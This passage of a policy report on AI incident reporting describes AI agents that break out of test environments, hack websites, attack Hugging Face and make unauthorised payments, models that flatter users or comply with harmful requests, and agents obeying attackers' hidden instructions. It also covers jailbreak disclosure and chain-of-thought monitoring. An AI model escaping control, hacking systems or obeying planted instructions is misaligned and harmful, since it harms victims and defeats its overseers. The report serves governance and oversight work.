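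The White House announced the dates later, after officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. By the same day, they are to announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance. These dates make it possible to see whether a company is late, but there is no penalty for missing them.

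On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

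The task force has been blunter than the Accord. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael's job is to build the system through which developers will alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Yet participants in the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan relays. Clayton has since said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), and by 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards. For now, powerful officials are demanding reports, but no federal statute defines an AI incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. A prudent company will probably report the dramatic cases, since officials could find out about them anyway,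 but it is under much less pressure to report a near miss that nobody outside the company can see.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, whether or not they affect an outside party. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment would qualify, but one that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions would not, because the attacker has instructed it. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

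Under the voluntary SI incident practices issued by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, a developer should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and tell the public where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should meet their existing legal duties and voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. It adds that members of one of the NIST consortium's task groups commented on the document, a rare piece of visible work by that body.

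All ten practices are voluntary, so American developers must follow only the narrower of the two definitions.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published its brief on incident reporting on 18 September, before either the Accord or the federal practices. Its author, Zaheed Kara, compares the duties in the American states and the EU and recommends seven changes. Each addresses a gap in the current rules:

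1. Developers should have to report near misses. Most of the current definitions wait for harm, so an agent that tries to break out and fails usually goes unreported.
2. Duties should include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Several of the agents that broke out in 2026 were still in tests, and a rule about products on the market may miss them.
3. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should lead to an independent investigation. The EU doesn't require one, and the voluntary investigations of 2026 had a limited scope that left important questions open.
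4. It should be easier to attribute an agent to its developer. A company that finds an unknown agent on its servers may not know whom to call, and the developer may not know that it has something to report.
5. The law should specify which data developers must preserve. Investigators can't reconstruct an agent's actions from logs that the company has already deleted.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours for candid, early reports, because a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to say little and say it late.
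7. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, authorities should check that they do, and the lessons should reach the whole industry. A report under the current rules can be complete and punctual without changing anything at the company that files it or at any other.

The federal practices cover near misses as well as training and evaluation. They ask companies to preserve evidence, and they recommend working with independent auditors. Because they are guidance, however, they can't create a right to investigate a company that refuses. Only lawmakers or regulators can offer a safe harbour that would hold up in a lawsuit.

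Of the seven recommendations, only the one about lessons would require sharing information with other developers. The other six would produce more and better reports. It makes sense to improve reporting first, since an authority can't pass on what it hasn't received, but a government could adopt all six and developers would know no more about each other's failures than they do now.

### Burden, over-reporting and exposure

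Developers object to the work of reporting incidents. A single event could soon require notices to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, with different forms and deadlines, while the engineers needed to prepare them are still trying to shut an agent down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of reporting in other safety-critical industries, discusses combining a mandatory threshold with voluntary channels. Such a system could keep the legal duty for serious events and use a lighter procedure for smaller ones. Staged reports also help. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can file a brief first report, then update it about every four weeks until it files a final version. The developers' objection is strongest where several governments require the same information in different forms, but it is a weak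 argument against reporting itself because the duties fall on a handful of very large companies.

More reports can also make the important ones harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its issue brief that a poorly designed mechanism may be "too broad to be actionable or too narrow to enable meaningful oversight". If, hypothetically, five developers each ran 10,000 agents a day and one run in a thousand produced a near miss, an authority would receive 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year. If CAISI spent its entire budget on reading them, it would have about $550 for each.

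Developers could sort events before reporting them, sending severe cases individually and minor ones as monthly counts. Hoefer values near misses mainly for their patterns, such as which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the failure, and counts would show many of these. But sorting requires an agreed scale of severity, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a scale, each company will decide for itself which events are minor. A legal duty to report every near miss would be premature for the same reason.

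The hardest objection to answer is that reports can expose sensitive information and create legal risk. An honest report may reveal a weakness that attackers could use, or engineering methods that a competitor would like to copy. Confidential handling addresses much of this concern. California, for instance, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Confidentiality is less help with legal risk, because the authority that receives the report may itself use it against the developer. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed, and on what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

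The companies' legal risk is uncertain. Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. Clayton called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with industry, but said in the same interview that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Ferguson helps lead the task force that wants early warnings and also chairs an agency that can take companies to court, which might worry a cautious lawyer.

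*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests a safe harbour for companies that take part and legal sanctions for those that misreport negligently or deliberately. Without the sanctions, a company could be protected even if its report left out the most serious facts. A safe harbour would go too far if it excused the conduct as well as protecting the report, because a careless company could then escape liability by reporting what it had done. A narrower rule would stop others from using the report in court but leave them free to prove the same facts from other evidence.

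The US government has only partly taken up the idea. At its 12 November meeting, the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the task force also advised agencies to limit the liability of AI companies for 12 months. This claim needs better support, because Emergent is a software vendor and CNA's report mentions no such protection for AI developers.

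### From one developer to one authority

Reporting duties connect developers to authorities, but not directly to each other. If six developers report to one authority, there are six ties, none of them between developers. If all six report to four authorities, in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, there are 24 ties, and still none between developers. More reporting laws will therefore give governments more information but may not give developers any.

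The authority is thus a broker. It resembles Provan and Kenis's lead organisation in that everything passes through it, but the developers did not choose it to run a joint effort, and its main job is to supervise them. None of the authorities in the table above has a duty to tell one developer what it has learnt from another, and the EU's confidentiality rules make officials cautious about sharing such information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers need a detailed understanding of the risks just as governments do, but the laws have so far provided mainly for governments to gain it.

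California's annual summary comes closest to sharing reports with other developers, but it is slow. If an agent found a new way out of a common type of test environment a week after one summary appeared, other developers using that type of environment might wait almost a year to read about it, and the description would be too general to help them fix the flaw. Anonymity is also hard to provide when there are so few developers. Rivals could often guess which of half a dozen companies had the accident, especially if the summary included enough technical detail to be useful.

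An authority could still tell every developer within a day that agents had escaped through a particular weakness, without saying where or when. PPC Land reported that the June executive order included an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Clearinghouses usually collect information to redistribute it, so this one might be able to send such alerts, at least about software vulnerabilities. The reporting system that Michael is building could do the same if its designers let it send information as well as receive it.

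Companies can also share information directly, but their legal protection for doing so was uncertain at the end of 2026. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps businesses share information about digital threats with each other and with the government. It also protects companies when their monitoring for attacks might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. CNA reported in November that the law would expire in December.

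## Councils and networks of governments

When an AI agent affects people in another country, a developer's report to its own government may not reach them. Suppose an agent being tested by an American company breaks into a Canadian hospital's computer systems. Even if the company tells the US government at once, the Canadian government has to wait for US officials to pass the news on. Governments have several arrangements with each other that could help, from a council of ministers to a planned hotline between rivals.

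### The Trade and Technology Council

The European Union and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021. European commissioners and US cabinet members led it, and officials worked in ten groups between ministerial meetings. It had no founding treaty and no independent secretariat, so it resembled the informal intergovernmental organisations that Vabulas and Snidal describe.

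On AI, the Council mostly worked towards common rules. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two sides tried to align their definitions, their approaches to risk and their priorities for technical standards. One product was a shared list of 65 AI terms. American and European reporting duties still differ mainly in what counts as an incident, so shared definitions would have been useful if legislators had adopted them.

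American and European officials credited the Council with helping them coordinate export controls on Russia in 2022. It could therefore support joint action when both sides urgently wanted the same thing, but it had no comparable success on AI. It was also not a place to send a warning about a runaway agent or work out what the agent had done.

The sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, was the last before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the Council appears to have been dormant since. The ministers could stop meeting without withdrawing from a treaty or closing an office.

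### The network of institutes

CAISI and UK AISI belong to an international network of similar institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

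The members' main joint activity is testing. In the first exercise, in 2024, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. A second exercise covered ten languages. In 2025 the members moved on to testing agents for hacking ability, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

Joint tests show whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. If a British team rates a model as dangerous and a Japanese team rates it as safe, the model may be worse at Japanese, or the teams may have worded their questions differently. Until the institutes know the cause, neither government can rely on the other's findings. The network is therefore most useful for setting common rules, at least on measurement. Shared methods could also help explain an incident, because a second institute could repeat the first one's tests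 and check its conclusions.

The network is less suited to urgent warnings, which are not among the four areas of work its founding members gave it: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Officials who have run joint tests can still call each other informally in an emergency. The network's members may also be learning less from the country with the most frontier developers, now that CAISI no longer publishes its research.

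China is not a member of the network. Kerry and colleagues note that China signed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. Chinese universities and research institutes have formed a safety network of their own.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, a series of meetings at which officials exchange views. They have also agreed on a separate channel, which is meant to be a direct line for telling each other about incidents.

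Presidents Biden and Xi approved talks on AI in 2023, and delegations met in Switzerland the next year, but the talks went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

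On 20 September 2026, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in New York. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). Trump and Xi took up the idea in Washington later that week. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

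The agreement left the details for later. A source on the Chinese negotiating side said that time had been very short and that the governments planned to deal with specifics in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which relayed this remark, suggests that the specifics might be how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report. Its author, 玉渊谭天, is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so the list is a guide to Chinese thinking but not an official agenda.

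Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China were still creating their direct channel on AI, according to Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

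Bessent claimed more, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

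The officials' dialogue was planned for November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and reported that preparations were going through the two countries' trade negotiations. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. The leaders discussed AI at their Shenzhen summit, but that conversation can't replace the meeting where officials were supposed to settle how the channel would work.

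Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to do it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in both countries don't currently supply the necessary information. China's government has broad power over its companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI and none is a specialised counterpart to CAISI, so it isn't obvious which of them would respond if the US government made contact.

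Experts also disagree about the threshold for a call. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent copied files from a Chinese ministry and damaged nothing, Washington would have to call under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, even though Beijing might well take the intrusion for espionage.

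The channel could be most valuable in that situation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. A phone call would offer limited reassurance, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Logs of the agent's instructions would be more convincing, but sharing them would show a rival government how the developer's systems work. A call made before the victim has noticed anything may be credible without revealing as much, because an attacker would rarely give itself away. But the government can make such a call only if the developer notices the breakout early and reports it at once.

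So far, the two governments have a forum for discussing common rules, and Bessent hopes to use it to exchange good practice on testing models before release. They can't exchange warnings until the channel is in place. As both governments described it, the September agreement didn't cover jointly investigating or responding to incidents.

### The Norwegian-Finnish initiative and Singapore's pilot

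A larger group of governments has organised without either power. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, its members signed a declaration calling for human control of frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, lead the initiative.

Reports differ on the number of signatories. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) counts 22 countries and the European Commission. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* counts 21 original countries and nine that joined soon after, which would make 30. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

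The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. But most frontier developers are in the United States or China, where the signatories cannot make any of this mandatory. The Commission is a partial exception, because it can enforce the AI Act against foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

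Støre and Stubb hosted a virtual meeting on 28 October to discuss the next steps. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then test secure ways of collecting and exchanging that information, identify practical difficulties, and only afterwards consider a wider framework. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead separate workstreams and build on existing efforts.

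His model was international aviation, in which investigators study near misses as well as accidents and aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft may send a representative. In AI, the equivalent of the designing country would usually be the United States or China, so a pilot project without them would usually lack the country that developed the system under investigation.

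Wong's proposal partly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely only on developers. He pointed out that businesses and governments that use frontier models also experience serious failures and near misses, many of which fall outside existing reporting duties. Singapore or Kenya could collect such reports from its own hospitals and banks without American or Chinese cooperation. If banks in five countries reported that the same agent had made unauthorised payments, a sixth country could use those reports as a warning. Explaining the failure would still require the developer's records.

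The pilot is still a proposal. The declaration makes a general contribution to common rules, and a shared set of incident categories would be a more practical step. Wong's workstreams might eventually organise joint action, but his plan aims to learn from incidents rather than stop one in progress.

### One central body or many networks

Some people see this assortment of forums as a sign that AI needs a central authority. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's Sam Altman have called for one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kerry and colleagues, however, consider attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and defend what they call a distributed network of networks.

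Kerry and colleagues argue that no single government or body knows enough to keep up with AI, because developers can't fully predict what their models will do, and both the models and their uses keep changing after release. They conclude that several groups should work on different problems, each with whichever companies and experts it needs. They expect some efforts to duplicate others but think this is useful, since duplicates act as natural experiments and one forum can continue when another fails. They compare the arrangement to the internet, where data can take another route if a connection breaks.

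Small groups also have a political advantage, because like-minded countries can agree on more than the whole world can, and others can join later. The G7's work on generative AI is one example. In 2023 the EU and the United States agreed in the Trade and Technology Council to develop a code of conduct. The White House then obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 used these as the basis for a code that it adopted late that year. Another 49 governments have since formed a group to support the code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has developed a way for companies to report whether they follow it. The Council stopped meeting, but the G7 had already taken up its idea of a code.

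This is good evidence that networks can spread common rules, but weak evidence that they can deliver warnings. Governments can copy each other's principles over several years, whereas a warning about an escaped agent may be useless after a day. Networks of governments also differ from the internet in that routers forward data automatically, while officials choose whether to pass on an embarrassing report. Suppose a warning can take three routes and each fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail only one time in eight. But if all three depend on the same official in Washington agreeing to release the news, and that official refuses half the time, the warning fails half the time however many routes there are.

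Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect such dependence. He accepts that companies, experts and civil society groups take part in most international work on AI, but argues that states still make the decisive choices by setting the agenda, negotiating the commitments and carrying them out. He also notes that only a few states participate continuously in the most important forums, so large gaps can remain even when there are many frameworks. Countries outside these frameworks gain nothing when existing members join another one. Kerry and colleagues recognise this problem and want to include more countries, especially poorer ones.

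Natorski's point about states doesn't strengthen the case for a central authority, though, because states would have to create that too. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. China wants the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A strong central regulator would have to start without the United States, which is home to the developers whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026. Kerry and colleagues are right that the realistic choice at present is between several partial arrangements and none.

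Governments could still pass on warnings through a central body without centralising regulation. The IAEA plays this role for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border. The state can do this directly or through the IAEA, which forwards the information, and each state names a contact point. The United States and China are both parties. A similar convention for AI would leave each country free to regulate its own developers. Like the US-China channel, it would need an agreed definition of an incident, a known office in each country and companies that report incidents to their governments promptly.

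## Informal contacts among developers' staff, officials and researchers

Developers' reports to governments rarely reach rival developers, and the Frontier Model Forum passes information only to its members. Executives, researchers and officials can avoid both limits by talking to each other directly. Most of these conversations leave no public trace. The documented ones are unrepresentative, because they usually became public when the participants wanted attention or when a court, a journalist or a campaign group revealed them.

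### Executives

Sworn testimony has confirmed one private contact between the leaders of rival developers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a board member, testified in 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He said that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders on a call the weekend after the dismissal. The merger did not happen, but newspapers had reported the approach at the time, citing unnamed sources.

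Most of the contact on safety that outsiders can see consists of executives responding to each other in public. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These exchanges need no meeting, and anyone can check later who promised what. They work better for setting common rules than for sharing warnings, since a public warning about an unrepaired weakness also informs attackers.

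### Safety staff at rival developers

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own internal tests to check the other's released models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that both companies relaxed some of the external safety filters that would otherwise have interfered with the tests. Researchers could hardly have arranged that without their employers' consent, so the exercise was informal only in that no charter or law required it.

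Anthropic's team examined OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside two of its own Claude models. In the most laborious part, an AI agent built on Claude played a user in invented situations and tried to get the model being tested to behave badly. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them.

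The team found no severe misalignment in either company's models. Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied when simulated users asked for help with bombs or illegal drugs. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, then released parallel reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the joint evaluation the first of its kind. Bowman and colleagues say they learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results and improved their own tools by testing OpenAI's models. These are the participants' own assessments, although a company has little reason to invent faults in its products.

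The exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models was more useful for comparing methods than for warning anyone, because all the models were already public. The teams also couldn't examine the models in much depth. Anthropic's researchers had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and they advised against precise comparisons between the two companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI remained commercial rivals while their safety teams cooperated. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use. TechCrunch reported instead that a separate OpenAI team had lost its access, and that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said this was unrelated to the tests. In either account, further testing depended on both companies' goodwill.

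Staff of rival developers have also jointly proposed common rules. In July 2025, about 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. People or other models can read this text and sometimes notice that a model is planning something harmful. The researchers warned that future training methods might make the text less revealing. They asked developers to measure how much it reveals and to take this into account when training and releasing models.

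Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of the evaluator Apollo Research were the paper's lead authors, and their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. UK AISI and Apollo were well placed to bring rival developers together because neither sells a competing model. However, the paper created no way to check whether developers follow its advice. The companies' staff agreed that chains of thought matter, but the companies found it harder to show them to each other, as Anthropic's testers had just learned.

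### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of this research. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

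The site listed 1,171 signatories at first. A day after publication, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) relays an early count by company, which Andrew Trask made by searching the site and comparing the results with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

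| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn's numbers are rough, but the differences are large enough to show that support was most widespread at Anthropic.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters story. An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred to list him under his pseudonym, so they were evidently choosing how to present the signatories. Mowshowitz infers from the many prominent names that the organisers focused on senior staff. He also assumes that people argued privately over the wording, which is likely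 but undocumented.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An Anthropic engineer therefore took little risk by signing, so a single signature is weaker evidence of strong personal conviction. But the endorsements made the letter a stronger signal between companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helps create common knowledge, in which people at each developer know that people at the others are worried, and know that the others know it too. A series of private calls would do this much less well, because each caller would have to guess what the rest had heard.

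The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether that will ever be necessary, but considers it negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter for understating the danger and leaving it unclear which risks it meant. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks it had to be to attract so many signatures. If he is right, the difficult negotiation about when to slow down, and by how much, has not started.

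The letter has not led to a pacing tool so far. The White House Accord, which followed two months later, included no way to slow development. Amodei's September essay and the US-China talks addressed related concerns, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced them.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees jointly signed an open letter about military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. The signatories urged their own employers to resist similar pressure while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

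The same people appear repeatedly in these efforts. Pachocki, Zaremba and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Anca Dragan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic all signed *Pacing the Frontier* and co-wrote the paper on chains of thought. Perez also worked on the mutual evaluations. The overlap suggests that a fairly small circle of researchers stays in touch, although two people can sign the same text without having spoken.

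### People who change jobs

Many of these people know each other because they used to be colleagues. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. Schulman helped found OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic a few months before he took part in its half of the mutual evaluations.

Others have moved between developers, evaluators and government. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI.

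These moves are public, but their effect on coordination mostly has to be inferred. A former OpenAI engineer at a government institute probably knows which team to call about a strange test result and how to phrase the question. Confidentiality agreements still limit what former colleagues may tell each other about unreleased models. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also go easy on it. The same relationship can therefore speed up a warning or weaken supervision, and a list of career moves doesn't show which happened.

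### Reporting flaws from outside

Outside researchers who find a flaw in a model have to get the developer's attention, and most have no former colleague there to contact. In this field, a flaw is anything about an AI system that allows it to violate a safety or security policy or have other undesirable effects, with jailbreaks as the typical case.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that developers can't find all the important flaws themselves. It called for standard reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. The 2026 follow-up, *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, examined how reporting works at present by comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI companies.

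To report a new jailbreak, a researcher must find a reporting channel, check whether it accepts jailbreaks, fill in the form and wait. Many researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels, or which one to use. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher whose jailbreak also works on other companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately. Several times, researchers informally asked Longpre's team where to send a flaw that affected more than one developer.

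Many companies have no suitable channel for reporting AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 48% of model providers ran disclosure programmes for AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The difference matters when a small company builds an app on a large developer's model, since a user may report a flaw to the app's maker, who can't repair the model. Legal restrictions also deter researchers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that many terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings.

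Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the most direct claim that personal contacts matter, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In their experience, it took "personal outreach to contacts" on the relevant teams to draw attention to findings. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, through an official email address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

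Personal contacts at a developer bring attention to a reported flaw but don't guarantee a fix. Gleave has contacts at many developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that companies dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. They are describing their own experience and campaigning for a better system. The size of the advantage will remain unknown until someone compares how quickly developers respond to similar reports with and without a personal introduction, though xAI's silence suggests that the official route can fail completely.

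Some formal programmes also prevent researchers from using their contacts. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that cover everything they find. A participant who discovers that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to tell a friend who works there. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model lets anyone submit a report without such an agreement and tell other affected developers about it.

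Longpre and colleagues built the FLARE-AI system to make personal contacts less necessary. The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system rejects the report and refers the researcher to specialised authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the researcher fills in as few as six required fields, and the system turns the answers into a machine-readable report. The researcher can then send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

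This would let people know where to send a report, but the recipient might still not reply, and a company that receives more reports may take longer to get to each one. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, which helped to improve it, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Access to the drafting of the EU Code

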